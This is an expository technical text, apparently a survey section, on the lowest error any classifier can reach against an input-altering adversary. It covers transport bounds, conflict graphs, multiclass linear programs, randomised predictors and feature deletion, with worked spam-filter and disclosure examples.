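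In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof for an adversary who can move any input by at most ε. The corruption sets of two inputs then overlap if the inputs are at most 2ε apart, because the adversary can move both to the midpoint. Their proof uses Strassen's theorem, which gives the transport cost without constructing a transport plan. The cost is the largest value, over all closed regions A, of the probability of one class inside A minus the probability of the other class within 2ε of A.

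Pydi and Jog also showed that, with equally likely classes, the predictor can do no better than a coin toss (L* = 1/2) exactly when one class can be rearranged into the other without moving any probability farther than 2ε. A cruder lower bound uses only W, the average distance that probability must travel in the best rearrangement: L* is at least (1 − W/2ε)/2. If W equals ε, no predictor can guarantee an error below 1/4. Pydi and Jog warned that bounds of this type are often too loose for practical use.

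The results above concern the number of errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the transport approach to other losses, such as the cross-entropy commonly used in training.

### An exact answer for Gaussian data

Continuous data rarely permit an exact formula for L*, but Bhagoji and colleagues found one for two Gaussian classes. The classes are equally likely, have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ. The adversary may add to any input a vector z from a closed, convex set that is symmetric around zero, for instance all vectors whose coordinates lie between −β and β. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Then

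L* = Q(α*), where α* = min over allowed z of √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) )

In this formula, α* is half the distance between the class means after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can, measured in units of the data's spread.

The proof again shows that a lower and an upper limit on L* are equal. Suppose the adversary subtracts a fixed z from every input of the class with mean μ and adds z to every input of the other class. The predictor then faces two Gaussians with means μ − z and −(μ − z), and the lowest possible error is Q of half the distance between them. With the adversary's best z, this error is Q(α*), which is therefore a lower limit on L*. The upper limit comes from a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of wᵀx for some vector w. The adversary's strongest attack on it shifts wᵀx by the largest allowed wᵀz. Bhagoji and colleagues used convex duality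 to show that, for the right w, the classifier's error under this attack is also Q(α*). A linear classifier is therefore optimal here among all predictors.

The best linear classifier usually depends on the adversary's budget β. When Σ is the identity and each coordinate can change by at most β, the adversary's best z moves every coordinate's mean towards zero by β, or to zero if the mean is smaller than β. With one strong feature of mean 2, 100 weak features of mean 0.2 each, and a β of 0.2, the adversary removes the difference between the classes in all the weak features and reduces the strong feature's mean to 1.8. The optimal error is Q(1.8), about 3.6%, and the optimal classifier uses only the strong feature.

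| Classifier | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary (all 101 features) | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Best with β = 0.2 (strong feature only) | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The weak features are useful together when nobody tampers with them, so dropping them raises the clean error from 0.2% to 2.3%. This trade-off disappears when the adversary's set has the same shape as the spread of the data, for example when Σ is the identity and the adversary can move an input by a fixed Euclidean distance. The same classifier is then optimal for every budget, and α* falls by β.

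Pydi and Jog (2019) worked out optimal predictors for several other one-dimensional cases, including uniform and triangular distributions, and observed that the decision boundary can be sensitive to the budget.

### How the calculation scales

The network of pipes also gives a practical way to calculate the optimal error, because there are fast algorithms for finding the largest flow. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of pipes. The algorithm requires whole-number capacities of moderate size, so one would first round the probabilities to multiples of a small unit.

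The number of pipes depends on how many options the adversary has. If each clean input can become at most m received inputs, and each received input can come from at most m clean ones, then an input can have up to m² conflicts. With m = 10, a million inputs can have up to 25 million conflicts in total, because ten inputs that share a received input form at most 5 × 5 conflicts among themselves. Sending the flow from each label-0 input through the received inputs it can become, and from there to the label-1 inputs, gives the same largest flow with at most 11 million pipes.

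The calculation can be quite short for a finite sample. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 pictures from each of two classes and computed all four million distances between a picture in one class and a picture in the other. They replaced each distance by 1 if it exceeded 2β and by 0 otherwise, then passed the table to a standard solver that pairs up the two classes so that the total is as small as possible. This gives the exact optimal error for a distribution spread evenly over those 4,000 pictures.

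This calculation becomes impossible when the graph has to contain every possible input. A record with 100 yes-or-no attributes has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30. Even writing down the optimal prediction for every record would take too long. However, a predictor who has received one record needs a prediction only for that record.

### Predicting for one received input

A local algorithm answers a question about one part of a large problem by examining only the surroundings of that part, and all its answers are consistent with a single overall solution. Feige and colleagues designed one for the vertex cover. They assume that the predictor can look up the probability and correct label of any clean input, list the inputs it can be changed into, and list the clean inputs that a received input could have come from. This is reasonable if accurate records are easy to label and the only difficulty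 is that a record may be inaccurate.

Given z, the predictor lists the clean inputs that could have become z, at most m of them, and checks whether each is in the cover. It outputs the label of the first one it finds outside the cover. The worst-case error is at most the weight of the cover plus the probability that the algorithm fails.

We still need a way to decide whether an input belongs to the cover without computing the whole cover. Suppose for now that we have a large fractional matching. An input is exposed if its matching weights add up to less than its probability. If a matching and a cover are both optimal, the matching weights of every covered input must add up to its full probability, and no conflict with positive weight can have both ends in the cover. An exposed input must therefore be outside the cover, so all the inputs it conflicts with must be inside. If one of these has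 a conflict with positive weight to another input, that input must be outside, and so on. Along such a path from an exposed input, inputs an odd number of steps away are inside the cover and inputs an even number of steps away are outside.

In the six-message example, a, c, e and f are exposed. The message d is one step from a, and b is one step from e, so the rule puts exactly b and d in the cover. If the message be arrives, it could have been b or e. Since e is exposed, the predictor answers "spam".

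In a huge graph the nearest exposed input may be far away, so the algorithm limits its search. It randomly picks an odd number r no larger than ℓ, which controls the accuracy, and one side of the graph, and uses the same choices for every query. If no alternating path of at most r steps reaches an input from an exposed one, the input belongs to the cover if it is on the chosen side. The result is always a cover if the matching has no short defects, as explained below. Cutting off the search can put both ends of a matched conflict in the cover, which wastes weight, but this happens to any given conflict with probability at most 1/ℓ. The expected weight of the cover is therefore at most (1 + 1/ℓ)L*. With ℓ = 10 and an optimal error of 0.15, the guaranteed error would be at most 0.165, apart from the small chance of failure.

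These defects are augmenting paths, along which a matching can be enlarged. Suppose the adversary in the six-message game had started by putting weight 0.05 on each of b–d and a–d. This uses up b and d but forces an error of only 0.10. The path e–b–d–a connects two exposed messages. Adding 0.05 to e–b, removing 0.05 from b–d and adding 0.05 to a–d raises the total to 0.15. The local algorithm needs a matching with no augmenting path of 2ℓ + 1 steps or fewer.

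In 2013, Yishay Mansour and Shai Vardi published an algorithm that finds such matchings locally when all inputs are equally likely. For a graph with n inputs and a bounded number of conflicts per input, it decides whether a given conflict is in the matching in time proportional to (log n)⁴, and it fails with probability at most 1/n. Feige and colleagues extended it to unequal probabilities. The running time grows slowly with n, since the base-2 logarithm of 10^30 is only about 100. But it also includes a constant factor that depends on ℓ and on the number of conflicts per input, and Feige and colleagues write that the known upper bounds on this factor "might be prohibitively large". They ran no experiments, so the method is best read as a proof that local prediction is possible.

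The search can't be limited to a fixed size either. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in networks where each vertex is a processor that exchanges messages only with its neighbours, in rounds. *No Sublogarithmic-time Approximation Scheme for Bipartite Vertex Cover* (2012) showed that finding a cover sufficiently close to the minimum takes a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as log n, even if each vertex has few neighbours. *Approximate Bipartite Vertex Cover in the CONGEST Model* (2020) gives a randomised algorithm that finds a cover within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum in a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/ε³, which matches that growth in n.

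## Three or more labels and the value of randomising

With two labels, the conflict graph determines the optimal error, and some deterministic predictor attains it. Both of these can fail with three labels.

Suppose three equally likely inputs lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and their labels are red, green and blue. An adversary who can move each input by at most 1 can move any two of them to their midpoint, but can't bring all three to one point. An adversary with a reach of 1.2 can also move all three to the centre of the triangle, which is about 1.15 from each corner. In both cases the conflict graph has an edge between every two inputs. Yet the optimal error is 1/2 against the weaker adversary and 2/3 against the stronger one, so it can't be calculated from pairwise conflicts alone.

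### The conflict hypergraph and its linear program

A hypergraph is like a graph, except that its edges (hyperedges) can join any number of vertices. The vertices of the conflict hypergraph are again the clean inputs. A group of inputs forms a hyperedge if they all have different labels and the adversary can turn each of them into the same received input. With K labels, a hyperedge has at most K members. Single inputs and smaller groups within a hyperedge also count as hyperedges.

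The predictor now outputs a probability for each label, and its loss is 1 minus the probability of the correct one. Feige, Mansour and Schapire showed in *Robust Inference for Multiclass Classification* that a hypergraph determines the best strategies of both players. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, wrote the solution as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist:

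1 − L* = max over q of p·q, subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p lists the probability of each clean input.
- q lists, for each clean input, the lowest probability that the predictor gives to its correct label, whatever the adversary turns the input into.
- B is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each hyperedge and a column for each clean input. An entry is 1 if the input belongs to the hyperedge.

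The product p·q is then the predictor's accuracy against the worst alterations. The condition Bq ≤ 1 means the values of q in any hyperedge add up to at most 1. Every predictor satisfies it, because the members of a hyperedge have different labels and can all become the same received input z. The probabilities the predictor gives those labels at z can't add up to more than 1.

Conversely, any q that meets the conditions corresponds to a predictor. Given z, the predictor assigns each label a probability equal to the largest q among the clean inputs with that label that could have become z. The inputs that supply these largest values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The predictor can assign the remaining probability to any label.

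With two labels, the only hyperedges are single inputs and conflicts, so setting q to 0 on a minimum vertex cover and to 1 everywhere else solves the program.

### The adversary's strategy

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight y(e) to each hyperedge e:

1 − L* = min over y of the sum of all y(e), subject to y ≥ 0 and Bᵀy ≥ p

The last condition means that, for each input, the hyperedges containing it must have a total weight of at least that input's probability. Such weights "cover" the inputs, and the adversary wants the cover with the smallest total weight.

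To turn a cover into a strategy, the adversary picks for each hyperedge e one received input z(e) that all members of e can become. When it sees x, it chooses a hyperedge e containing x at random, with probability at most y(e)/p(x), and sends x to z(e). These probabilities can sum to 1 because the weights of the hyperedges containing x add up to at least p(x). Each label then arrives at z(e) through e with probability at most y(e). Only one label can be predicted correctly at a time, so e adds at most y(e) to the predictor's accuracy.

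If the weights cover each input exactly, a hyperedge with k members contributes probability k·y(e) to one received input. The predictor can label y(e) of this correctly and gets the other (k − 1)·y(e) wrong. A hyperedge with three members therefore causes twice as much error as one with two members and the same weight. With two labels, the error is the total weight on the conflicts, which is the weight of the fractional matching.

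The 2018 paper describes the same pair of solutions as a maximum fractional independent set and a minimum fractional set cover. It also gives a local algorithm for predicting one received input at a time. The algorithm's running time depends only on the accuracy required, the size of the largest hyperedge and the largest number of hyperedges that share an input, and not on the number of possible inputs. But the search for a near-minimum vertex cover with two labels has to grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The two results are compatible because a vertex cover includes an input entirely or not at all, while the 2018 algorithm approximates a fractional solution. The algorithm's guarantee is also relative to the best accuracy rather than the lowest error, which makes it weaker when errors are rare. For example, if the best accuracy is 85%, falling short of it by a tenth raises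 the error from 15% to 23.5%.

In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022), García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extended the transport approach to several labels. Their version moves the distributions of all K classes at once and also applies to continuous data. They found that the adversary can plan its attack by considering groups of at most K inputs.

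### Three inputs that collide only in pairs

Consider again the red, green and blue inputs and an adversary with a reach of 1. A deterministic predictor must give a single answer at the midpoint between red and green, so the adversary can make it wrong about one of the two. The same applies to the other pairs, so at most one of the three inputs is safe and the worst-case error is at least 2/3. Always answering "red" achieves 2/3. Sharing the midpoints equally is worse. If the predictor answers "red" between red and green, "green" between green and blue, and "blue" between blue and red, each input has a midpoint at which the answer is wrong, and the worst-case error is 1.

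A randomised predictor can toss a fair coin at each midpoint to choose between the two labels possible there. Any other point can come from only one input, so the predictor gives that input's label. Every input then gets its correct label with probability at least 1/2, so the worst-case error is 1/2. This corresponds to q = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) in the linear program.

The adversary can force this much by sending each input to each of its two midpoints half the time, which gives each pair a weight of 1/6. The predictor then always receives a midpoint at which two labels are equally likely. Dai et al. and García Trillos et al. found this three-input example independently.

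The gain from randomising depends on the probabilities of the inputs, as the following optimal errors show.

| Probabilities of the three inputs | Deterministic predictor | Randomised, only pairs can collide | Randomised, all three can collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If only pairs can collide, the coin toss guarantees an error of 1/2 whatever the probabilities are. It helps only when no input has a probability of 1/2 or more, because otherwise the predictor does at least as well by always giving the most common label.

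Randomising stops helping once the adversary can move all three inputs to the centre. The hypergraph then has a hyperedge with three members, so the three values of q can add up to at most 1. The predictor minimises its error by setting q to 1 for the most likely input and 0 for the others, which gives the base-rate error. The new collision doesn't increase a deterministic predictor's optimal error, because the pairwise collisions already limited it to one safe input.

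The optimal error can also jump when the data or the adversary's reach changes slightly. In the triangle, an adversary with a reach of 0.99 can't cause any errors, but one with a reach of 1 can force an error of 1/2. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* gives an example where the data change. Three classes have corruption sets that meet at a single point, and the optimal error is 2/3. An arbitrarily small shift that separates the third class from the other two lowers the optimal error to 1/3.

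### When randomising can help

Meunier and colleagues proved that randomising does not reduce the lowest achievable error when there is no adversary. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) examines when it helps against an adversary if the predictor may use any rule. The paper studies the randomisation gap, the lowest worst-case error of any deterministic predictor minus the lowest of any randomised one.

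For a deterministic predictor, each value of q is either 0 or 1. The inputs with q = 1 are those it always labels correctly, and no hyperedge can contain more than one of them. Such a set is called a packing, and finding the packing with the greatest total probability is the set packing problem. A randomised predictor can use any value of q between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into fractional set packing, the linear program above. The randomisation gap is the difference between the maximum values of these two problems.

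The randomised optimum is usually easier to compute than the deterministic one, which requires solving a set packing problem that is NP-hard and so unlikely to have an efficient method for all cases. The linear program for the randomised optimum can still be very large. Three classes of 1,000 inputs each give about a billion groups that might be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore also solved it with only the hyperedges of up to m members. Leaving out constraints can't raise the computed error, so this gives a lower bound on the optimal error. The bound is the exact optimal error of an easier game in which the predictor also receives a list of m labels, chosen by the adversary, that includes the correct one.

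Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate the gap with five equally likely inputs in a ring. Each has its own label and can collide only with its two neighbours. A packing can't include two neighbours, so it contains at most two of the five inputs, and the best deterministic predictor has a worst-case error of 3/5. A randomised predictor can set every q to 1/2 by tossing a coin between the two possible labels wherever neighbours collide, which gives a worst-case error of 1/2. No randomised predictor can do better, because the adversary can give each of the five neighbouring pairs a weight of 1/10. These weights cover every input exactly and add up to 1/2.

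Three labels are enough for this, since labelling the inputs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 around the ring still gives neighbours different labels and so keeps all the conflicts. But the number of inputs has to be odd. In a ring of six, a deterministic predictor can protect every other input and achieve an error of 1/2 without randomising. The gap between deterministic and randomised error shrinks in longer odd rings, from 1/10 with five inputs to 1/14 with seven.

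Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that randomising can help only if the conflicts contain at least one of three structures:

- an uncovered clique, which is a group of inputs that can all collide in pairs but can't all collide at one point, like the three inputs in the triangle;
- an odd hole, which is a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of inputs, each of which conflicts only with its two neighbours;
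- an odd anti-hole, which is the reverse of an odd hole, since each input in the ring conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first is the advantage that a randomised predictor gains because some cliques have no common received input. The second is the gap that would remain if every clique had one. By a known result in graph theory, the second part is zero for all probabilities exactly when the conflict graph has no odd holes or odd anti-holes.

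If one of the structures is present, some choice of probabilities produces a gap, but other choices may not. For example, the triangle contains an uncovered clique but has no gap when the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. A computer can check for the structures in polynomial time. Deciding whether the gap for given probabilities reaches a given size is much harder (co-NP-complete), so a fast test that is always correct is unlikely to exist.

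None of these structures can occur with two labels. Three inputs can't all have different labels, which rules out uncovered cliques. Labels would have to alternate around a ring, which is impossible if its length is odd. Odd anti-holes are ruled out for the same reasons, because one with seven or more inputs contains three that all conflict with each other, and one with five inputs is a ring of five in a different order.

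Uncovered cliques can't occur if the adversary's only limit is a fixed maximum change to each coordinate, as in many experiments on images. For each input, the values the adversary can give to one coordinate form an interval. If every two of these intervals overlap, they all share a point. Combining the shared points from all coordinates gives a received input that every input in the clique can become. The triangle example therefore needs a different limit, such as one on Euclidean distance. Odd holes and anti-holes are still possible under the per-coordinate limit.

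### How large the gap can be

The gap can come arbitrarily close to 1/2. The simplest construction by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extends the triangle to K equally likely inputs, each with its own label and all at the same distance from one another. The adversary can move each input exactly half that distance, so it can bring any two inputs to the same point, but never three. A deterministic predictor can guarantee the correct label for only one input, so its worst-case error is 1 − 1/K. A randomised predictor still achieves 1/2 by tossing a coin between the two possible labels. With ten labels, the errors are 0.9 and 0.5.

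Another construction works even when the adversary's limit applies to each coordinate separately, and it needs far fewer labels than inputs. It starts with a conflict graph with no triangles, such as the ring of five, and repeatedly replaces the graph with six linked copies of itself. Each step multiplies the number of inputs by six but the size of the largest packing by at most four, and creates no triangles. After five steps there are 38,880 inputs, and a deterministic predictor can protect at most about 5% of them. A randomised predictor can still guarantee an error of 1/2 because no three inputs collide.

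These examples show what is possible, but they aren't evidence that real data behave this way. Dai and colleagues calculated optimal errors for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a limit on the Euclidean size of the alteration. In problems with three classes, three-way collisions made no difference until the optimal error exceeded about 0.4. One calculation for all ten CIFAR-10 classes included about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way collisions, and they didn't change the result. For alterations of the size that researchers normally test, the lower limit for randomised predictors was close to an upper limit for deterministic ones, so Dai and colleagues expected little benefit from randomising.

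A developer who has only a few trained classifiers to choose from can benefit from drawing one at random, even with two labels. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an exact condition for two classifiers. It depends on the proportion of inputs for which the adversary can make each classifier wrong, but not both with the same alteration. If this proportion is greater than the difference between the two worst-case errors, an even draw beats both classifiers. Otherwise, the developer should use the better one alone.

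The firm with two bonus rules meets the condition, because the manager can defeat either rule, but not both at once, for 40% of employees, and the rules' worst-case errors differ by only 10 percentage points. A fair coin toss between two classifiers can never bring the error below half that of the worse classifier. For the firm that limit is 30%, and its coin toss gives an error of 35%.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) made the broader claim that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one in worst-case error. This doesn't hold for two labels if the predictor may use any rule.

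### An adversary who can foresee the draw

All these gains require an oblivious adversary, one that knows the predictor's probabilities but not the result of the draw.

If the adversary can foresee the draw, the gap disappears. It then knows every answer the predictor would give, so it faces a deterministic predictor, whose worst-case error is at least the deterministic optimum. An average over such predictors can't be lower. In the triangle, randomising can then increase the error. Suppose the predictor tosses a separate coin for each midpoint and the adversary can see all three results. The red input is safe only if both of its midpoints come up "red", which happens a quarter of the time, and the same holds for green and blue. The error is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for always answering "red".

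An adversary who can try repeatedly doesn't need to predict the random draws. If a spammer needs to get only one copy of a message through and the filter makes a new draw for each copy, a filter that is right half the time has about a 97% chance of letting through at least one of five copies. The filter can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same received message. However, the spammer can then send trial messages to learn which answers the filter has drawn, and choose his alterations accordingly.

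## What the power to erase does to the optimal error

In every example so far, the errors that no prediction rule could avoid occurred because the adversary had given inputs with different labels the same received input. This is called an erasure. A received input z erases the difference between x0 and x1 if their labels differ and z belongs to both ρ(x0) and ρ(x1). The predictor must then give the same answer, or the same set of probabilities, at z whether it came from x0 or x1. With two labels, the pairs that the adversary can erase are exactly the conflicts in the conflict graph.

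A predictor that knows ρ can reverse any alteration other than erasure. Suppose the adversary can replace a photograph of a cat or a dog with its negative. The predictor lists the clean photographs that could have become the one it received. If no cat photograph is the negative of a dog photograph, every photograph on the list has the same label, so the optimal error is zero. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs may still do badly on negatives, even though they contain the information it needs.

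Whether the predictor can undo an alteration depends on what else the adversary could have done. Suppose each record is a single yes-or-no answer, which is also its label, and both answers are equally common. If the adversary must flip every answer (so that, unusually, x is not in ρ(x)), the predictor flips each answer back and is always right. If the adversary may flip an answer or leave it alone, a received "yes" could originally have been "yes" or "no", and the optimal error is 1/2.

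The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it erases anything. Turning an image into its negative changes nearly every pixel but does not raise the optimal error. But an adversary who can delete one word from a product review can make "I would not buy this again" identical to a favourable review. Bhagoji and colleagues call two inputs "adversarially indistinguishable" if their corruption sets overlap. They point out that their transport cost is not a true distance, because it can be zero between different inputs. The relation is also not transitive. In the six-message game, a and d can both become "ad", and d and b can both become "bd", but a and b have no received input in common.

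Giving the adversary more options never lowers the optimal error, and it can raise the error only if the new options create new conflicts. Even a corruption set with a million members doesn't raise the optimal error if it overlaps with no set belonging to another label.

### A blank that any input can become

The extreme case is an adversary who can turn every input into the same blank. Every two inputs with different labels then conflict, so the conflict graph has all possible edges between its two sides. A vertex cover must include the whole of one side, because if it left out one input on each side, it would miss the conflict between them. The cheapest cover is the side with less probability:

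L* = min( P(label 0), P(label 1) )

This is the base-rate error. The same result follows without the graph, for any number of labels. If the adversary blanks everything, the predictor receives the same input every time and can do no better than name the most common label. A predictor who always names that label has the base-rate error whatever the adversary does. With three or more labels, it may not be enough for inputs to collide in pairs, as the triangle showed. The adversary must be able to turn all the inputs into the same blank.

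Once the adversary has this power, the number and quality of the features no longer affect the optimal error. A filter that uses a thousand features of each message has the same optimal error as one that uses none.

In the six-message game, the optimal error was 0.15 and the base-rate error 0.30. Adding the blank to all six corruption sets raises the number of conflicts from three to nine. The three spam messages now form a cover of weight 0.30 and the three harmless messages form one of weight 0.70, so the optimal error rises to 0.30, the smaller of the two weights. The adversary can force this error by blanking all the spam and 3/7 of the harmless messages. A blank is then equally likely to be spam or harmless, with probability 0.30 each, so the predictor's error is 0.30 whichever label it gives the blank.

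The adversary doesn't need the blank for every message, as the optimal errors for more limited powers show.

| Messages that the adversary can blank | Optimal error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.15 |
| d, e and f (all the spam) | 0.15 |
| c and f | 0.20 |
| c, e and f | 0.30 |
| all six | 0.30 |

The adversary gains nothing by blanking only spam, because any blank must then be spam. Blanking both the harmless message c and the spam message f creates a conflict between them where there was none, and adds the whole probability of f to the error. If the adversary can also blank e, it can match all the spam with harmless messages, pairing d with a through the old garbled version, and e and f with c through the blank.

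In general, when there are two labels, the adversary can force the base-rate error exactly when every group of inputs with the rarer label conflicts with inputs of the other label whose total probability is at least that of the group. This is a weighted form of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matchings.

### How close the adversary can bring the two classes

Most adversaries can erase some differences and not others. A formula that covers them all follows from the earlier result that L* is the largest value, over adversary strategies P, of the sum over z of the smaller of D_P(z, 0) and D_P(z, 1). The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of their difference, and all the joint probabilities add up to 1, so

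L* = (1 − G)/2, where G = min over P of the sum over z of |D_P(z, 1) − D_P(z, 0)|

G measures how far apart the two classes remain after the adversary has brought them as close together as it can. It equals 1 if the adversary can erase nothing. It can't fall below the difference between the two labels' probabilities, and at that minimum the formula gives the base-rate error. In the six-message game, the labels' probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, and the blank lowers G from 0.70 to the minimum of 0.40.

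If the labels are equally common, G is the total variation distance between the two classes' received inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. G then equals the transport cost C. Pydi and Jog note that with no adversary, the transport cost is the total variation distance between the clean classes.

The predictor can't widen this gap by processing z, because processing can merge or relabel received inputs but can't separate two that have already become identical.

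### A label copied into several features

Redundancy protects a label against partial erasure, but how well depends on whether the predictor can tell which features were altered. Suppose the labels 0 and 1 are equally common, and each clean input has k features, all equal to its label. The adversary may change at most r features of each input.

If the adversary can only delete features visibly, leaving a gap, a single surviving copy reveals the label. The two corruption sets overlap only if the adversary can delete all k copies, so the optimal error is zero for r < k and 1/2 at r = k.

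Undetected flipping does harm at a much smaller r than erasure does. The adversary can turn k zeros into any record with at most r ones, and k ones into any record with at least k − r ones. These sets overlap if 2r ≥ k. If 2r < k, a majority vote is always right. With six copies, the optimal errors are as follows.

| Copies the adversary can change | Visible deletion | Undetected flipping |
|---|---|---|
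| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An adversary who can delete s of the k copies and flip r others does harm once 2r + s ≥ k. After s deletions, k − s copies remain, and flipping half of them produces a tie, so one flip has the same effect as two deletions.

The same arithmetic applies in coding theory, which studies how to send messages through unreliable channels. There, "erasures" are symbols that the receiver knows are missing, and "errors" are wrong symbols in unknown places. A symbol counts as erased in coding theory even if the message can still be recovered, whereas here erasure means that the difference between two labels is lost. The repetition code, which sends a symbol k times, can recover from k − 1 erasures but only from fewer than k/2 errors. More generally, two inputs that differ in d features conflict under visible deletion if r ≥ d, and under flipping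 if 2r ≥ d. Unlike a code's designer, who can choose messages that differ in many places, a predictor has to accept the inputs as they come, although it only needs the differently labelled ones to be far apart.

The jump from 0 to 1/2 comes from the copies being perfect. Suppose there are three copies, each independently correct with probability 0.9. With no adversary, a majority vote has an error of 2.8%. If the adversary can flip one copy, the vote is right only when all three copies were originally correct, which happens 72.9% of the time, so the error is 27.1%. If the adversary can instead visibly delete one copy, the predictor can answer with the remaining two when they agree and toss a coin when they don't. It errs half the time when exactly one copy was wrong (24.3% of cases) and always when two or three were (2.8%), for a total error of about 15%. In both cases the adversary has a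 matching that forces exactly this error, so no predictor can do better. With three perfect copies, neither adversary could cause any errors.

### Feature deletion

Globerson and Roweis studied this kind of partial erasure in 2006. They note that a deleted feature may be known to be missing, take random values or be set to a constant. They designed their classifiers for deletion that sets a feature to zero, which can be as mild as visible deletion or as harmful as flipping.

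For example, if all k copies are 0 for label 0 and 1 for label 1, the adversary can't alter a label-0 record by setting features to zero, and a single remaining 1 proves that the label is 1. The adversary therefore does no harm until r = k. If half the copies are reversed, so that they are 1 for label 0 and 0 for label 1, every record contains k/2 ones. The adversary can then turn records of both labels into all zeros by changing k/2 features, so harm begins at 2r = k, as it does with flipping.

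Globerson and Roweis let the adversary delete up to K features from each input, and the set can differ between inputs. They limit the number of deletions because an adversary that could delete every feature would, in the worst case, leave no access to the true data. Their linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The adversary knows the weights and deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. Training minimises the hinge loss under this attack, which is a convex upper bound on the number of errors.

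They also considered an adversary who must delete the same features from every input. This adversary is weaker, as is the one who picks a modification rule before the input is drawn. But the training problem seemed harder, and they found it tractable only when there were few enough possible deletions to go through one by one.

Much of the harm that a deletion does to a trained classifier comes from how the classifier weights its inputs rather than from lost information about the label. A linear classifier that puts all its weight on one of the k copies fails as soon as the adversary deletes that copy, even though the others still show the label. Globerson and Roweis addressed this kind of harm, which a better choice of weights can prevent. They trained classifiers on pairs of handwritten digits that were hard to tell apart, with 50 examples of each digit, and then removed up to 150 of the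 784 pixels in the test images. Their method lost less accuracy than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier trained without accounting for deletions. For fours and sevens with 50 pixels removed, it did best when trained for only 25 worst-case deletions, probably because the test pixels were removed at random, which does less harm than worst-case deletion.

The paper also shows digits with the 50 most damaging pixels deleted, including a five that ended up looking like a three. That resemblance is enough to mislead a linear classifier, but erasure would require some picture of a three to become identical to the altered five.

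On 5,000 e-mails from one author's mailbox, 40% of them spam, the robust classifier did better than the standard one with up to 20 words deleted. Beyond that, the error of both settled at 40%, the share of the rarer class, which is the error every predictor would have if all the words were erased. But the classifiers had learned from only 50 messages, so they may have reached that level while the remaining words still distinguished some spam from legitimate mail.

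### Blanks from a sender who wants something

A real spammer has no reason to blank anyone's messages but his own. Suppose the adversary in the six-message game with the blank is such a spammer, so harmless messages always arrive unaltered. The filter can then treat everything except a, b and c as spam. The spammer can't produce any of these three, so the filter makes no errors.

The same sceptical rule does badly against the zero-sum adversary, who can cause an error of 0.70 by garbling or blanking every harmless message. A cautious rule, which answers "spam" only to d, e and f, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

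| Filter | Error against the spammer | Error against the zero-sum adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical: "harmless" only for a, b and c | 0 | 0.70 |
| Cautious: "spam" only for d, e and f | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Economists worked out the logic of the sceptical filter for sellers who know more than buyers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but can't lie. If he says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller discloses, he discloses everything.

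Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but can't misreport it. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In a variant where the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the worst one reported.

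In both models, the sender can withhold information but not falsify it, which corresponds to visible deletion rather than flipping. Grossman defends this assumption by pointing out that if buyers can check a statement afterwards, a seller could guarantee a true one at no cost. Buyers would therefore treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

The reasoning starts with the sender who has the best news. He gains by revealing it, so only the others stay silent. The one with the best remaining news then gains by revealing his, and so on down to the worst. In the zero-sum game this process never starts, because the adversary gains nothing from a correct answer about any message. It can blank both harmless messages and spam, and if it blanks everything, a blank message has a 30% chance of being spam, the same as before any message arrived.

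Milgrom's model has an equilibrium like this, in which the salesman reports nothing useful and the buyer ignores him. Milgrom rejected it as unnatural because a buyer who received precise information would surely use it, and a salesman with good news would therefore provide it. That objection fails against a zero-sum adversary, who has no reason to inform the predictor.

Scepticism can also do harm when blanks have innocent causes. Milgrom noted that his result holds only if the buyer can detect that the seller is withholding something. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the seller's information is occasionally inconclusive, so a seller who knows his product is poor stays silent, and the buyer can't tell him from one who has nothing to report.

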